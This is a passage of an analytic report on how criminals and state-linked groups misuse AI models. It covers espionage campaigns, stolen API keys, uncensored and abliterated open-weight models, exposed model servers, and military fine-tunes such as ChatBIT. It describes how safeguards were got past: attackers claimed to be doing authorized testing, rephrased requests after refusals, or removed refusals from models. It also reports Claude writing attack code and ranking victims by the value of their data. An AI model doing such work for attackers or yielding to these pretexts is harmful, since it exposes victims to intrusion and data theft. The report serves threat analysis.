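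According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, the attackers connected Claude Code to existing open-source hacking tools. They used 30 of the techniques in a standard catalog of attack methods, no more than some of the low-risk users in the same study. They stood out because their skilled work had gone into software around the model that let it link those techniques together and decide what to do next.

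Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes two more espionage cases. In one, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. Its operators used AI to run phishing campaigns, enter commands on victims' systems, sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data and rebuild malware that security products had detected. Anthropic calls its attribution "consistent with" public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. This wording is more cautious than the "high confidence" Anthropic expressed in the 2025 case.

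The evidence of a state link is even weaker for GTG-10007, a team of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. Two members were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive security. The team targeted roughly fifty organizations, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says some of what the team collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not name a government sponsor.

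None of these three cases required a custom model. In the 2026 cases, the attackers used versions of Claude that Anthropic sold to the public, which were not its strongest models.

In September 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported Google's finding that criminals and state-sponsored groups were increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks. On November 16, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were moving beyond basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work together autonomously.

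### Stolen keys and resold access

A thief who steals an API key or session token (the data that keeps a user logged in) can sell it or use it while the owner pays for the computing. It also hides the thief, because the AI company's records list the activity under the rightful owner. Anthropic reports that some criminal groups now steal only access to AI, which they sell through brokers. Many of the stolen keys come from customers who accidentally publish them in code or apps.

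In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform. Anthropic does not link the hacktivist to any government.

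Criminals who break into a company for other reasons also take its AI keys. Anthropic suspects that several of the intruders it caught were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking platforms, tricked one AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing keys for several companies' models. The attacker then tried similar methods on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The stated goal was to gain access to a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, and every attempt to reach it failed. The attempt to steal access to a better model suggests that training a weaker one had little appeal.

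Attackers can also open accounts in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes automated systems that register accounts, use up their free trials and move on to new ones. Intermediary software then gives the customers of these systems anonymous access to premium models. Bans are therefore a weaker penalty, because another account is already available.

Buyers of cheap access may not get the model they paid for. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, which Anthropic does not name. Its software also installed a program that stole customers' real Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Xanthorox's developer had also misrepresented what he was offering, by passing off a commercial model as his own, so an attacker's belief about which model he used is weak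 evidence of which one it was.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to the same catalog of attack methods, MITRE ATT&CK.

Most of these people wanted help with preparation, most commonly malware development (560 accounts, or 67%). Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. About 80% used Claude Code.

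The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the person's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. More users were asking for help operating inside networks they had apparently already entered. The researchers acknowledge better detection may explain part of the increase.

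The sample is large but not representative, because it includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and that researchers had enough detail to classify. One person may have held several accounts. The published totals do not separate criminals from state-linked groups, so the 67% figure can't be attributed to either group alone. An attacker who relied entirely on a private model would not appear in the data.

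### One hacker and at least 14 companies

Anthropic and Google sell the models involved and choose which cases to publish. The security research firm OALABS had an independent source. A hacker had broken into a server and used it as a base for attacks, and the server's owner copied the hacker's working directory before cleaning the machine. According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the directory held more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, and evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies.

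The hacker used a software developer's installation of Claude Code. He compromised the developer's server on February 2, 2026, and two weeks later copied the whole installation to a machine he controlled. The logs still contained the developer's earlier work, so the total of 1,000 sessions may include some unrelated to the attacks.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who told Claude that the work was authorized security testing. He gave vague instructions, and Claude worked out most of the details. It researched exposed systems, wrote attack code, checked that it had gained access, and collected data. Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one, mostly when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. He usually got around them by rephrasing the request, and Claude eventually ranked the victims by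 how much their data might be worth.

The logs don't show that he earned anything. He also asked Claude to edit his résumé, which included his full name and education, and later confirmed his home internet address to Claude. Based on this and other evidence, the researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. They describe a criminal and don't suggest that he is linked to any state.

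This is a single case, but the logs include both sides of the conversation and the commands that followed, so they are good evidence that someone with little skill could use stock models to break into companies. OALABS noted that the models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were already at least a generation old.

### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

On August 4, 2026, Cisco Talos published an analysis of a larger set of logs, which attackers had exposed by mistake. The logs came from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor (another coding tool) and Gemini. Talos calls the collection significant but does not say how many logs it contains or what period they cover, so its results are best read as a set of cases. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that the hackers relied mostly on closed models and that some appeared to use compromised business accounts.

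Talos found that users usually got past safeguards by claiming to have permission, and it found no sophisticated methods. Some users said they were taking part in a hacking competition or looking for bugs in return for a reward. Companies can't easily block such requests, because professional testers make them too.

The results were uneven:

- An operator whom Talos judged, with medium confidence, to be a French speaker built a system for stealing passwords and keys. Its target list contained 9,180 hosts, and the recovered files suggest that it collected data from 54 of them, or 0.6%.
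- A user with little programming knowledge got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model began to object only after it had supplied the basic tool.
- A Chinese-speaking operator let an AI agent take more than 4,200 actions in two long sessions. It found a way to watch recordings from live-camera services without an account, but failed to take over a server.
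- A Brazilian Portuguese speaker had a model try about 1.9 million passwords against a website without finding one that worked. This user may have been a security consultant doing at least some authorized work.

These descriptions are based mainly on the language in the files. Talos points out in another case that language alone cannot establish nationality, and it does not attribute any of these four operators to a government.

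Talos looked at how well attackers' finished tools worked and concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines how much he can get out of AI. Guru and colleagues rated how dangerous each person's use of Claude was, and found that technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of their risk score, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both findings can be true, because a beginner can ask for something dangerous and still be unable to repair it when it breaks. The user with the televisions had to keep arguing with the model to get his software fixed.

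Refusals can therefore slow an attacker down even when they don't stop him. One Spanish-speaking operator spent a long time trying to get a model to look for weaknesses in apps on Telegram, then gave up and switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

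## Uncensored open-weight models run by attackers

The Spanish-speaking operator who gave up on a reluctant model could easily have downloaded one that seldom refuses. Cisco Talos notes that Ollama, a free program for running language models on a private computer, comes with several. Many such models are available, but investigators have publicly tied few attackers to them. Two pieces of malware that contact open-weight models, LameHug and CLOSEDQUORUM, use ordinary versions running on other companies' servers.

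### What attackers gain and give up

Attackers who host their own models avoid the monitoring and account bans that come with commercial ones. This is partly why *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, calls an open-weight model without safeguards "close to an ideal terrorist technology." ThreatDown compares downloaded models, which are free and send no prompts to a provider, with GhostGPT, a criminal chatbot that costs about $50 a week and sends every prompt through a provider that could record it.

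This privacy has limits. OALABS reconstructed the hacker's break-ins from session files on a compromised server, without help from the AI companies. An attacker who keeps chat logs from a private model could be exposed in the same way.

Uncensored models refuse far fewer harmful requests than ordinary models. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a follow-up to the Malla study, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) sent harmful requests to both and counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of 227 stock phrases. Uncensored models answered 69% of the requests, compared with 23% for ordinary models. For malware requests, the figures were 89% and 30%. A response without a stock refusal may still be useless, but GPT-4o also rated the uncensored models' answers as far more harmful, at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.9 for ordinary models.

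*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, tested 20 modified models and found that they complied with substantially more unsafe requests than unmodified models, which complied with 19.2% on average. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a benchmark in which two models without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests about terrorism.

In return, the attacker usually has to accept a weaker model. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a 32-step attack path. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. The institutes tested the version Moonshot runs on its own servers, where the safeguards didn't stop the model from trying to develop exploits. An attacker might therefore gain little from using an uncensored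 copy for that task.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so a person working alone is likely to choose a model hundreds of times smaller. Removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at other tasks. Privately run models therefore suit attackers who need secrecy or no refusals more than they need capability. An attacker with a stolen key to a leading commercial model has less reason to run a private one.

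### Who alters the models

An attacker who downloads an uncensored model relies on a stranger's work, and even the people who publish these models have often modified them only slightly.

Lin and colleagues looked for uncensored models on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. Testing every model would have taken too long, so they mapped 17,104 models by their descriptions, the models they came from and the data used to train them. A program then inferred from examples the researchers had labeled that 11,598 models lacked safeguards. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 of these, and all were uncensored.

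About 75% of these models (8,647) were only compressed versions of existing ones. Publishers nearly always compressed them by storing their parameters as less precise numbers, so that they would run on cheaper hardware. Compression left the models about as likely to answer harmful requests as before. Another 744 came from merging existing models.

Far fewer publishers had removed safeguards themselves. The researchers identified 1,620 models made by training or fine-tuning and 548 made by "abliteration," which suppresses the internal pattern behind a model's refusals without training it on new examples. Only 12 descriptions mentioned training a whole model, and 27 mentioned fine-tuning all of a model's parameters. The researchers attribute these low numbers to the expense and time involved.

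Some models on the list never had safeguards. The most downloaded, with nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral AI released without any moderation. The list also includes GPT-J, which Rafael Morais named as the basis of WormGPT. An attacker with an "uncensored" model may therefore be using the original developer's file unmodified.

### What the download counts measure

In July 2026, ThreatDown searched Hugging Face for models with "abliterated," "uncensored," "heretic," "decensored" or "unfiltered" in their names. It found 15,865 uploads. After merging copies of the same model, it counted 6,644 distinct models, with more than 22 million downloads in the 30 days to July 4.

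Others can easily repeat this method, but it relies on labels that publishers chose, and ThreatDown did not test whether the models matched them. The count also leaves out uncensored models with other names. ThreatDown considered adding the word "dolphin," the name of a popular family of uncensored models, but left it out because it also returned general-purpose models.

ThreatDown's total is lower than the 11,598 Lin and colleagues found a year earlier, but this doesn't mean the supply shrank. Lin and colleagues counted compressed copies separately, while ThreatDown merged them, and the two teams defined an uncensored model differently.

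Neither total measures crime. Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person can download many models or the same model many times. People also want uncensored models for reasons unrelated to hacking. Lin and colleagues searched the models' descriptions for stated purposes and found 3,446 models for sexual or other adult role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity, less than 4% of the total. Security companies had published some of the 413, and professional testers need such tools.

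The researchers found 52 websites that used these models, of which 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. They also found 229 programs on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Most were for running a chatbot at home for harmless purposes. The researchers classed 14 as malicious, all of them for adult role-play or storytelling.

Some users of Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service, wrote prompts that implied child sexual abuse, though the service had begun to remove such prompts. Muah.AI ran two downloadable Dolphin models under the names "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)," which hid the models' origin.

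Lin and colleagues also looked for uncensored models on Hack Forums, XSS and BreachForums. They collected 16,106 listings and kept 32 after filtering and checking them. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other twelve, experienced users explained how to set up a private alternative to products such as WormGPT. Some criminals know about these models and recommend them to each other. But sellers often conceal which model they use, so a search for model names would miss those listings.

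The download figures don't show who downloaded the models or what anyone did with them, so they can't establish ThreatDown's conclusion that malicious AI is "moving offline." Its investigation also found that the criminal chatbots it examined mostly relied on commercial providers. Cases in which investigators linked a particular attacker to a particular model would be better evidence.

### CopyCop

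The clearest such case is CopyCop, a Russian covert influence network that publishes AI-written articles on fake news websites, mainly to weaken support for Ukraine. The network set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). The security company considers it very likely that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, runs the sites with support from a Moscow research center and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

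Recorded Future also judges it very likely that CopyCop's operators host uncensored models themselves. At a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were poor at promoting Russian news and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. He later told French journalists that he did not rely on commercial services, and the footage showed a script on his screen that called Ollama. Recorded Future found a login page for private chatbot software on a website linked to him. The Washington Post and the US Treasury had already reported that the GRU paid for his AI servers.

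Together, these clues make a strong case because they come from different places and include the operator's own words and screen. Any one of them could be misleading alone. Dougan might exaggerate, and a login page doesn't show which model is behind it.

The evidence for the exact model is much weaker. One article on a fake American news site still contained a message from the model giving January 2023 as its knowledge cutoff. Recorded Future looked for a version of Llama with a similar cutoff, then picked its two most popular uncensored copies, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored. Popularity is a poor way to identify a model, and Recorded Future acknowledges that a model's stated cutoff can be wrong. It also switches between Llama 3 and the later Llama 3.1, and between "likely" and "potentially" when describing the match.

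Other people altered both candidates and posted them on Hugging Face, so if the match is right, CopyCop's operators only had to download one, though Dougan also wanted to fine-tune models on articles from TASS, the Russian state news agency. ThreatDown's search terms would match Lexi but not Dolphin, so its count would miss a model that a Russian influence network may be using.

Self-hosting kept CopyCop's prompts away from Western AI companies, but it also caused problems. The model sometimes failed to follow formatting instructions or asked for clarification, and the websites published these replies as news, leaving public evidence that CopyCop was using AI. Recorded Future suggests that removing safeguards made the model less reliable. That is plausible, but both candidate models have only eight billion parameters and might have struggled anyway. An editor who read the articles before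 publication would have caught the mistakes.

### LameHug

On July 10, 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned that government bodies had received emails that appeared to come from a ministry representative. The attachment contained LameHug, a program that collects information about a computer and copies documents from it. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), the program sent written descriptions of these tasks to a language model, which turned them into commands for LameHug to run on the victim's computer.

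LameHug used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's open-weight coding model, through Hugging Face's API, so the attackers weren't hosting it. CERT-UA identifies the model by its standard name and mentions no alteration. The attackers probably didn't need to alter it, since an administrator might also ask for a command that lists a computer's hardware or copies a folder.

The attackers therefore had little of the privacy that a self-hosted model offers. Their requests went to a company that could, in principle, examine them or cut off access. The attackers also used the appeal of uncensored AI as bait. CERT-UA found a second version of LameHug in a file called "AI_generator_uncensored_Canvas_PRO_v0.9.exe," though "uncensored" did not refer to the model that LameHug used. MITRE ATT&CK notes that some of the malicious attachments imitated legitimate AI applications.

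CERT-UA linked the attack to APT28 with moderate confidence. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from the government service that oversees CERT-UA, describes APT28 as a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. MITRE's catalog lists the group as a user of LameHug without that qualification, but CERT-UA's wording better reflects how certain the link is.

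### CLOSEDQUORUM

CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency, uses language models to make more of the decisions. Fetterman (2026) described it for Cisco Talos on September 22, 2026, in *The Closed Quorum*. On a victim's computer, the program can query up to four models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini. Each model votes on the next step, and the program takes the step with the most votes without waiting for a person.

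DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral AI all publish open-weight models, so the developer could have hosted some of these models privately. CLOSEDQUORUM instead contacts all four through commercial services, using API keys that the developer adds when building the program. Nothing in Fetterman's account suggests that anyone altered the models.

Using several suppliers also gives the program some protection against account bans. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) explains that CLOSEDQUORUM can still query the other services if one is unavailable. An attacker doesn't need to run a server to get this protection, but each supplier can still see the requests it receives.

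Talos has no confirmation that anyone has used CLOSEDQUORUM against a victim. The publicly distributed version contained placeholder keys, so Talos worked out the design from the program's code and never saw the whole system run. Traces in the file led to the developer's posts, dating back to 2025, on forums about credit-card fraud, but Talos could not identify the developer.

Programs of this kind also seem to be uncommon. After LameHug, Fetterman expected a boom in malware that uses AI. About a year later he had found roughly nine named families, some of which researchers had made as demonstrations. While building a tool to search for others, he found about 20 more examples.

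### Servers left open to the internet

Outsiders can sometimes examine privately run models directly because many owners leave them open to the internet. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to everyone. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which maps internet-connected devices, to find such exposed servers.

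SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. The scans detected 36% of the servers only once, while about 23,000 servers accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. The number available at any one time was therefore much lower than 175,108.

The researchers also read the system prompts that some servers disclosed. On at least 201 servers, about 0.11% of the total, they found standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. This count is a minimum because many servers did not reveal their prompts. A Reuters article reprinted by Carrier Management (2026) reported that the researchers could see prompts for about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm. This measure is broader because a prompt can ask for something harmful without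 mentioning safeguards.

The figure of 201 doesn't measure how many servers ran uncensored models. Someone who has downloaded an altered model doesn't need a prompt telling it to ignore its safeguards, so the search could easily miss that server. An ordinary model may still refuse despite such a prompt. The prompt also doesn't show whether the server's owner is a criminal, a researcher or a curious hobbyist.

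The survey better shows what people run on their own equipment. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, a range that includes both CopyCop candidates. Of the compressed formats the survey recorded, 72% stored each parameter in about four bits, a quarter of the space a common uncompressed format needs. These choices suit modest hardware, and a criminal with a home computer would face the same limits.

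Attackers could also use a private model without owning one by sending requests to a stranger's open server. They would avoid the AI company's monitoring and leave the owner to pay for the electricity. SentinelLABS warns that this could help with spam, phishing and disinformation, but it does not report how often it happens. Nearly half of the servers also advertised that their models could use other software, which could let an intruder do more than generate text.

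### Malware in "uncensored" models

People who download uncensored models can become victims themselves. On November 26, 2026, a researcher who publishes as Düzgün on the security site malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) identifies five malicious models from two sources. By the next day, they had 2,428 downloads.

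The larger campaign, which Düzgün calls Mir2k, offered two "uncensored" models whose files hid a program that would let an attacker control a Windows computer remotely. The other campaign targeted AI coding agents. The "uncensored" label may have helped Mir2k find victims, since people looking for such models are used to downloading files from strangers.

The number of victims is uncertain. The article's title gives a figure of more than 2,400, but Düzgün notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads and that fewer users may have been affected. Some people may have downloaded a model without running the malware. Five models out of 3.27 million is a very small share, but the scan could only find the kinds of tampering it was designed to detect.

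The Mir2k attackers customized the files without training the models inside them. Düzgün's cleaning tool could remove the malicious additions and leave every parameter unchanged.

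## Fine-tuning by criminals and state-linked groups

The Mir2k attackers hid malware in models without needing to train them. Other people do train models for harmful purposes, and the best evidence comes from image generators. Among language models, the best-documented case is ChatBIT. Researchers linked to China's military made it by fine-tuning a model from Meta. Security companies also report that ordinary criminals fine-tune language models, but they publish much less evidence.

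### Deepfake models

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description. Two popular families, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux, have open weights, so users can train them further on pictures of a particular person. The new version can make any number of fake pictures, known as deepfakes, of that person.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of Oxford counted how many such versions anyone could download from Civitai, a website for sharing image models. They collected the records of every model tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439 as of December 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total.

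About 80% of these models carried a tag for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small add-on instead of changing the original weights. For example, if one part of a model is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, LoRA can train two narrow tables, one of 1,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 1,000, and add their product to the original. The two tables hold 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the original million. The model then behaves as if someone had changed its weights.

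People share these add-ons openly as small files, so researchers can find and count them, unlike the models hidden behind criminal chatbots.

The Oxford team found 2,804 uploaders of deepfake models. About half (1,397) had shared only one model, while one uploader had shared 975. Civitai lets users tip each other, but tips for all the deepfake models totaled only about $1,500, or about 50 cents per uploader, so few people were probably doing this for the tips.

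Not every download was for a criminal purpose. The same file can make an ordinary portrait of a singer or fake pornography of her. For ethical reasons, the researchers made no images with the models and judged intent from the models' names, tags and descriptions. Of the 34,439 models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" but only 0.1% had the tag "nsfw" ("not safe for work"). The 0.1% figure probably understates sexual use, because Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people and an honest tag might have drawn attention. The ban covered only pictures displayed on the site, not those a downloaded model could produce.

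The researchers also hand-labeled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models from Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 targeted identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. Hugging Face's rules required the subjects' consent, but none of the descriptions the researchers examined there mentioned it. Some people on Civitai's "Celebrity" list were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The data end in December 2024, and the Oxford Internet Institute has since noted that Civitai updated its policy.

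### Child sexual abuse material

Offenders have also fine-tuned models to make child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, examined one dark-web forum in December 2025 and found 202 custom models on offer, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Offenders had trained some of them to depict real victims. This is the clearest evidence that criminals fine-tune AI models, because these models have no innocent use and the foundation has legal permission to view and assess the material. The count covers a single forum, so it doesn't measure how many such models exist or how many people use them.

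The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. It identified 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the video total depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. Open-source video models also became much more widely available in 2025. It is unclear from these totals how much of the material came from fine-tuned models.

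Britain has responded with the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt a tool for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the defendant had used the tool to make an image. The law has defenses for people who investigate crime and for people who received a tool without asking for it and did not keep it for long.

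The bill received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, but in July the government's online text still listed the offense as not in force. The law also targets generators of intimate images, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *Online Safety* (2026), and that provision could cover some of the deepfake models in the Oxford count.

The Internet Watch Foundation found no US federal law that explicitly bans the generators. US prosecutors can charge people who produce the images, although one district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect private possession of AI-generated ones. European Union negotiators were still working on a directive that would criminalize creating, fine-tuning, possessing or distributing models designed to generate such images.

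### ChatBIT

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a language model for answering military questions, in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The paper lists their employers as two universities and two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body. The researchers wanted a model that could analyze open-source intelligence, meaning information from public sources such as news reports. They wrote that general-purpose models invented too many facts for this work.

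The researchers gathered about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B, an open-weight model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, into ChatBIT. The evidence for this training is better than the evidence for any of the criminal chatbots because the researchers described their base model, data and tests under their own names. They had a reason to exaggerate ChatBIT's performance but little reason to invent the training.

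They compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot built on the same Meta model. ChatBIT scored 2.39 points higher on a measure called BLEU, and 3.21, 2.26 and 1.59 points higher on three versions of another called ROUGE. Both measures score how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.

A wrong answer can share most of its words with the correct one. If the reference is "The laboratory is in Maryland" and the model writes "The laboratory is not in Maryland," the model's answer contains every word of the reference and adds only one, so it scores 91 out of 100 on a common version of ROUGE. A model fine-tuned on military dialogues would also tend to pick up their vocabulary and style, which could raise its scores without making it more accurate. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless concluded that ChatBIT was more accurate and reliable.

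*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung 2024) describes two sample questions from the ChatBIT paper. When the researchers asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT answered correctly and Vicuna did not. On a question about evaluating weapons, ChatBIT gave an in-depth answer and Vicuna a superficial one. These examples are more informative than the scores, but the developers chose them, so they may not be representative.

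News coverage made ChatBIT sound stronger and newer than it was. In the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. Cheung traces the 90% figure to a claim about Vicuna. A small lead over Vicuna on a measure of word overlap does not show that ChatBIT is close to GPT-4.

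Reuters also identified the base model as Llama 2 13B and dated its release to February 2023, but Meta released the first LLaMA that month and Llama 2 in July. The Chinese abstract lists the model as LLaMA-13B, so the researchers probably used the first LLaMA.

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of the company's models by the Chinese military was unauthorized. Meta's terms banned military uses and espionage, but the company had few ways to enforce those terms against people who already had the weights. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned what 100,000 records could achieve and called them "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models.

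Pineau's comparison mixes two stages of training. Meta had already trained the base model on about a trillion tokens, and fine-tuning normally uses far less data. A set of 100,000 records is enough to change how a model answers, though Pineau was right to ask whether the answers became more useful.

There is no public evidence that China's military has used ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang found that the paper did not specify whether the model had entered service, and they could not confirm its capabilities. The researchers wrote only that they planned to explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Cheung concludes that such adaptations are already improving China's defense capabilities, a much stronger claim than the tests can support.

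Whether ChatBIT counts as malicious is also debatable, because armies everywhere analyze public information. Days after the Reuters report, Meta was letting US military contractors use Llama, and Fortune (2024) observed that the Chinese researchers had done much the same thing without permission. ChatBIT is good evidence that a state-linked group fine-tuned an open-weight model against its developer's terms, but not evidence of an attack.

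### Military patents and purchases

There were other projects like ChatBIT. For the Recorded Future study *Artificial Eyes*, Haver (2025) searched Chinese military publications, patents and purchasing records for uses of generative AI in intelligence work. Haver judged it very likely that China's military and defense industry had adapted both foreign and Chinese language models for this work.

Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's developers, also appears on a patent application that the Academy of Military Science filed in December 2024. The application proposes fine-tuning a general model to write news briefs in Chinese from English-language websites, and it mentions Llama and several Chinese open-weight models.

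A research academy of NORINCO, a state-owned arms manufacturer, had a more ambitious plan. In October 2024 it applied to patent a system that would fine-tune a military model based on ChatGLM, a Chinese family of open-weight models. The training examples would draw on five kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals and reports from human sources, and military specialists would check the examples and add to them. China's patent office approved the application in May 2025, but the approval doesn't show that the system was built.

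The data may be hard to get. In 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Science complained that they lacked suitable material to train models on defense technology, partly because state secrets are hard to use. ChatBIT's developers avoided that problem by collecting their dialogues online.

The best evidence of actual use in Haver's study is a Chinese defense contractor's claim that it supplied the military with an intelligence model based on DeepSeek. Haver did not check the technical claims of any developer or contractor, and warned that they have an incentive to exaggerate. The study therefore shows that Chinese military organizations wanted specialized models and designed some, but it does not establish how widely they use them.

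Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China used Llama 2 in simulated air combat to help choose ways of jamming enemy radar. In Cheung's description, Llama sets the overall strategy while separate reinforcement learning agents make the rapid adjustments. Cheung reports that reward scores rose by about 25 to 31 percent, but this doesn't show that anyone trained Llama on the results.

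Cheung also calls direct preference optimization "reinforcement learning". This method trains a model on examples of better and worse answers, which can be prepared before training starts, and it needs no verifier to score the model's attempts. It is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to the outcome-based training described earlier.

### GoLaxy and surveillance tools

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, describe more alarming uses of AI than the ChatBIT paper does, but they are weaker evidence of fine-tuning. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that the company grew out of an institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University discovered the 399-page leak, which the university has since published as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

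GoLaxy publicly offers to analyze public opinion for Chinese companies and the government. In the documents, however, it claims that it can reshape opinion on the government's behalf, according to a New York Times report excerpted in the AI Incident Database. The company says its main product, the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, can target individual social media users. Defense One (2025) reports that GoLaxy had compiled profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and had run influence campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan.

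Benson told The Record that GoLaxy claims in the documents to serve China's national security goals, but Defense One found no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes GoLaxy as one of several businesses that help the Chinese Communist Party influence opinion abroad for profit. A company that sells such services has good reason to overstate its technology and connections.

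According to SC Media, Goldstein said that GoLaxy uses DeepSeek, but that would not require fine-tuning. A program could customize messages through the prompt alone, by giving an ordinary copy of DeepSeek a person's profile and requesting a message suited to that person. Even a plan to train a model would not show that GoLaxy had trained one, just as CopyCop's interest in fine-tuning does not show that it fine-tuned one.

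OpenAI has described another operation that used Chinese open-weight models. A ChatGPT user who appeared to have links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with status reports on covert influence campaigns. One draft mentioned 300 operators in a single province. The operation used locally deployed tools, including DeepSeek and Qwen, to write content and to monitor and profile people. "Locally deployed" means that the operators ran the tools on their own systems, not necessarily that they had altered the models. OpenAI learned of the operation because the user asked ChatGPT for help with the reports, and it could not observe models running elsewhere in the same way.

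Police in China have also taken an interest in Llama. Pomfret and Pang cite a June 2024 paper on using it to process large amounts of data and support police decisions. Cheung describes the models in such projects as "deployed" in a heading, but writes in the text that researchers were still studying how to apply them, for instance in the city of Yueqing.

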